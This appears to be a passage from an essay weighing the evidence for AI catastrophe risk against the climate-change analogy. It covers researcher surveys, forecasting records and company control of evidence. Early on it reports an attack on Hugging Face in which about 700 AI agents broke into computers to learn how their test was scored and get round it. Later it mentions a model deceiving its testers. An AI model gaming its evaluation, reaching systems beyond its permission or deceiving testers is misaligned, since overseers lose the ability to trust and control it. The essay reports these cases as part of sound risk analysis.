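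The evidence for AI risk is still weaker than the evidence for climate change was in 1980. By then physicists had known for more than a century that carbon dioxide absorbs heat, and Charles Keeling had been recording its rise in the air above Hawaii since 1958. Researchers track how fast AI models improve, but they have no accepted formula for using those trends to calculate the probability that a model will take control, as climate scientists can use carbon dioxide levels to estimate warming.

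The July attack on Hugging Face, where Luccioni worked when she made her objection, was an observed harm. According to SMARTmania, the outside investigators found that about 700 agents took part, mainly to learn how their test was scored and to get around it. So AI agents have broken into computers that nobody asked them to touch. Such break-ins are a long way from extinction, and the steps between them are still conjecture.

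Deborah Raji, a computer scientist who was then a Mozilla fellow, asked in 2023 why something had to be an "existential risk" to matter. It is a good question for people who use the climate analogy, because governments cut emissions to avoid floods, failed harvests and deadly heat, not because they expect everyone to die. An argument for AI rules based on preventing biological attacks, or the botnet that Amodei described in September, would be a closer parallel to climate policy than one based on extinction.

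AI forecasters do have a record on how fast the technology improves. *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares 18 months of predictions with what happened. Todd found that superforecasters (people with an excellent record of predicting world events) and the general public underestimated progress the most, and that AI experts underestimated it too. Mostly, only company leaders expected too much, and they were not far off. Someone who expected the advances they promised in six months to arrive in six to 18 months would have done well. Todd also scored his own forecasts, which he found too slow but better than most.

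AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) reaches a much harsher verdict than Todd's. By September it had graded five well-known predictions and marked only one as correct, that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Amodei, Altman and Musk each had a miss. The site is anonymous and picks the most prominent predictions, so these five are weak evidence. The two verdicts may also be compatible, because the ledger counts a prediction that comes true late as a miss, while Todd is more forgiving about dates.

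Todd's result is some reason to listen when company leaders say that powerful AI is coming soon. It is much weaker evidence about danger, because someone could be right about when machines will outthink people and wrong about what the machines would do next.

### People with no AI company to promote

Geoffrey Hinton is famous for his work on the technology he now warns about. In a BBC interview quoted in NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?*, he gave extinction a 10% chance. He gains less from such a warning than Altman does, so his should be more persuasive. But Hinton has been wrong about AI before. In 2016 he said that people should stop training radiologists because machines would soon do better, and hospitals still need radiologists.

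Yoshua Bengio has no product to sell either, although in 2025 he founded LawZero, a non-profit research group that depends on donors who worry about AI. He and Hinton have known each other's work for decades, so their warnings are not wholly independent. They shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science, with Yann LeCun, who says he isn't worried. LeCun now runs an AI company, so anyone who discounts Amodei's alarm because he runs one should discount LeCun's calm for the same reason.

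A larger sample comes from Katja Grace, who tried to contact Yudkowsky in 2008 and now leads surveys of AI researchers at a group called AI Impacts. Her fourth survey came out in September 2026, but she collected the answers in December 2024. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on a Hungarian business site, reports that Grace and her colleagues wrote to 19,874 addresses of people who had published in 2023 at five leading AI conferences or in one journal. About 10% replied, and 1,580 people remained after the team removed those it had invited by mistake.

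The main question was how likely it was that AI progress would lead to human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity. The average answer was 18.3% and the median was 10%. Grace also asked one version that specified humans losing control of AI and another that set a limit of 100 years. Across all three versions, 51% of respondents gave at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%. The median for the main question had been 5% in the 2023 survey, which Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues described in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*.

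The new sample probably underrepresents researchers at frontier developers, because those companies now publish less at the conferences Grace drew on. That is a flaw in a survey of the whole field, but it helps anyone who wants to know what people outside those companies think. Not all of these outsiders are disinterested, since many academics take grants from technology companies, but the grants would more likely make them reluctant to criticise the product.

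The low response rate is a bigger problem, because worried people may have been more willing to answer. In the worst case, everyone who didn't respond would have given less than 10%, and the worried group would shrink to about 760 people, or 4% of the addresses. That is far-fetched, since most people ignore surveys because they are busy. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Grace defends the 2023 round, which used nearly the same method. The invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", respondents received $50, and about 95% of those who started the survey finished it. She also found that people who had thought "very little" or "a little" about the effects of smarter-than-human machines gave a median of 5%, the same as everyone else, so activists can't have produced that figure.

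*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) shows how much a self-selected sample can differ. People who came to a Harvard event on AI existential risk because the subject interested them gave an average of 50.5% before it began, on a question adapted from Grace's. The researchers she surveyed in 2023 averaged 16.2%, though the wording and the date also differed.

Grace is less convincing when she argues that her team has little incentive to please its funders because funding for this kind of work is easy to find. It is presumably easy to find because some rich people worry about AI, and they might be less willing to pay for a fifth survey if the first four had found that nobody else shared their worry.

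The survey's wording is a bigger problem than its sampling. "Disempowerment" could include a world in which everyone is alive and comfortable but machines make all the important decisions. Grace admits that she doesn't know how much of the probability her respondents assign to literal extinction, and that some evidence suggests the share is low. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher in Amsterdam, took part in an earlier round and regretted it. He complained in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that the questions invited "baseless speculation about human extinction" without saying how it would happen. Grace replied that it is worth knowing whether most AI researchers consider the risk a concern.

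Small changes in a question can also change the answers a lot. The median forecast gave a 50% chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042, but it didn't give the same chance to the automation of every occupation until 2098. Machines that could do the first could presumably do the second, yet the dates are 56 years apart. In another team's research, which Grace discusses, people first read examples of rare events, such as the 1-in-300,000 chance of dying by lightning, and then gave their estimate in the form "1 in X". Their probabilities of extinction were almost a million times lower. Grace answers that, to her knowledge, nobody has repeated this result, and that someone who meant one in a million would round it to 0% or 1%, not 5%. This is a reasonable defence of the median, but climate scientists' measurements don't depend on how a question is worded.

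In *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, Karanam reports on a rival survey, in which her team at University College London questioned more than 4,000 AI researchers and found little sign that they were worried about an existential threat. Grace says that only 4% of the people invited to that survey responded, and that its organisers don't report trying to measure how non-respondents differed. Grace has an interest in criticising the survey, but a lower response rate does leave more room for error. The two results may not conflict, because a researcher can put a 10% chance on catastrophe when asked for a number and still worry mostly about disinformation.

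Other experts give high probabilities for smaller disasters. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), by researchers at MIT and the University of Queensland, asked 272 people who work on AI harms to assess 24 kinds of risk over five years. The experts thought 18 were more than 10% likely to turn catastrophic without further safeguards, and five were even with cost-effective safeguards, according to GlobeNewswire's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026). A catastrophe meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or something comparable. Hurricane Katrina cost more than $100 billion, so these are not estimates of extinction. The researchers recruited some experts through referrals and let others nominate themselves, and people who work on AI harms are likely to take those harms seriously.

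A survey of American national security professionals had a similar weakness, since the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, supported the study. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026) reports that most respondents put the risk of an AI-caused catastrophe at or above the level they would tolerate to keep the country's lead.

Grace's survey makes it very hard to argue that only people who profit from the fear of AI catastrophe hold it. Hundreds of published researchers, most of them outside the frontier developers, gave catastrophe a probability that would ground an airliner if it were the chance of a crash. The survey can't show that the chance of catastrophe is 10%, and Grace herself sees little reason to think such forecasts are highly reliable. The respondents also agree with one another much less than climate scientists do. Climate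 scientists can argue about whether doubling carbon dioxide brings 2.5°C or 4°C of warming, while Grace's respondents range from people who think AI catastrophe is almost impossible to people who think it more likely than not.

### The evidence that companies keep

Nobody owns the atmosphere, so the oil industry's critics could check its forecasts without its help. An outsider who wants to test claims about the most capable AI models depends on the company that makes them, which decides who may examine an unreleased model and how much to publish about failures in training. METR and Redwood Research examined the Hugging Face attack at OpenAI's invitation. Their report embarrassed OpenAI, which makes it more believable, but a company need not invite anybody next time.

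This makes outside opinion less independent than it looks. If Anthropic publishes an experiment in which its model deceives the people testing it, and 100 professors become worried after reading the paper, all 100 are relying on Anthropic's experiment. Those who accuse the companies of hype would expect such papers to exaggerate the danger. Yudkowsky and Soares say the companies routinely play it down. Without access to the models, a professor can't tell which is happening.

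Open-weight models help because anyone with enough computing power can repeat an experiment on them. But they tend to be weaker than the best models inside the companies, which the warnings are mostly about. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to admit embedded evaluators, who would help more if they could publish findings that the company disliked.

### ExxonMobil's imaginary pledge

Scott Alexander didn't think that admitting the danger of their products makes AI companies look better than oil companies. In *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"* (2023), he imagined ExxonMobil publishing an impressive statement on climate change. In it, the company says that preventing climate change is its core value and that it has talked at length to the world's leading environmentalists. It makes firm commitments to do everything they recommend once climate change "starts to be a real threat", but it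 will go on pumping oil in the meantime.

An environmentalist would be pleased at first. Then he might ask whether climate change becomes a threat at a single moment, and whether that moment has already passed. He might also suspect that a company that makes its money from oil would never notice when the moment came. Alexander felt the same about OpenAI, which had just promised to be more careful as its models became more powerful. In its statement, OpenAI neither apologised for its past work nor slowed its present work.

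He did think the promise more believable from OpenAI than from ExxonMobil. Half a degree of warming is bad and a full degree is worse, whereas AI might be harmless up to some point and dangerous beyond it. GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, hadn't hurt anyone. If there is such a point, a company could sensibly sell chatbots now and become cautious later.

Alexander objected that harmless chatbots use up the time researchers have to learn how to control superintelligence. Forecasters on the website Metaculus had recently moved their date for superintelligence from 2043 to 2031, which would leave researchers eight years instead of 20. He suspected that the forecasters had overreacted, but he thought OpenAI had brought the date closer. In his revised comparison, environmentalists are on course to have solar power ready by 2045, but ExxonMobil invents a super-oil that will put every major city under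 water by 2031.

OpenAI argued in its defence that gradual releases give society time to adapt. Alexander answered that a company that believed this would release one model, wait for people to adapt, and only then release the next. OpenAI had launched ChatGPT in November 2022, helped Microsoft launch a chatbot in February, and planned to announce GPT-4 within months.

He then made better arguments for OpenAI than it had made for itself. Besides a version of the race argument, he suggested that fast progress now might make later progress slower and easier to watch. If researchers find all the clever shortcuts early, any further improvement will require enormous computers, which take time to build and are hard to hide. Researchers would then have longer to study AI somewhat smarter than people before AI far smarter than people arrived. He also thought an early accident might frighten governments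 into cooperating while there was still time.

Alexander was sceptical of this. OpenAI's rivals had matched its language models within months, so any lead it had gained was short. The safety researchers he knew already had more than enough to study in existing models. The plan also required companies that were racing now to behave perfectly later, when there would be much more money in racing.

Alexander thought OpenAI could make its promise meaningful by saying exactly what would trigger it. He compared this to ExxonMobil making a legally binding commitment to change its behaviour when warming passed 1.5°C. OpenAI's charter already had a clause of this kind, in which the company promised to stop competing with a safety-conscious rival that came close to building AGI first. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of the rival succeeding within two years. Alexander asked who would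 decide that the chance was better than even, and which rivals counted as safety-conscious.

By late 2026 the companies' statements had improved again, and they had paused some training for a few weeks at a time, which is more than the ExxonMobil in Alexander's analogy offered. They were still building more powerful models. The attack on Hugging Face was arguably the early accident Alexander had hoped for. It injured nobody and led the heads of rival companies to ask for a slower pace, but it had not produced the international response he wanted. He hoped such a scare would come about five years before the truly dangerous systems, because five months might be too little time to do anything useful. Coxon's "end of the decade" is three or four years after the attack.
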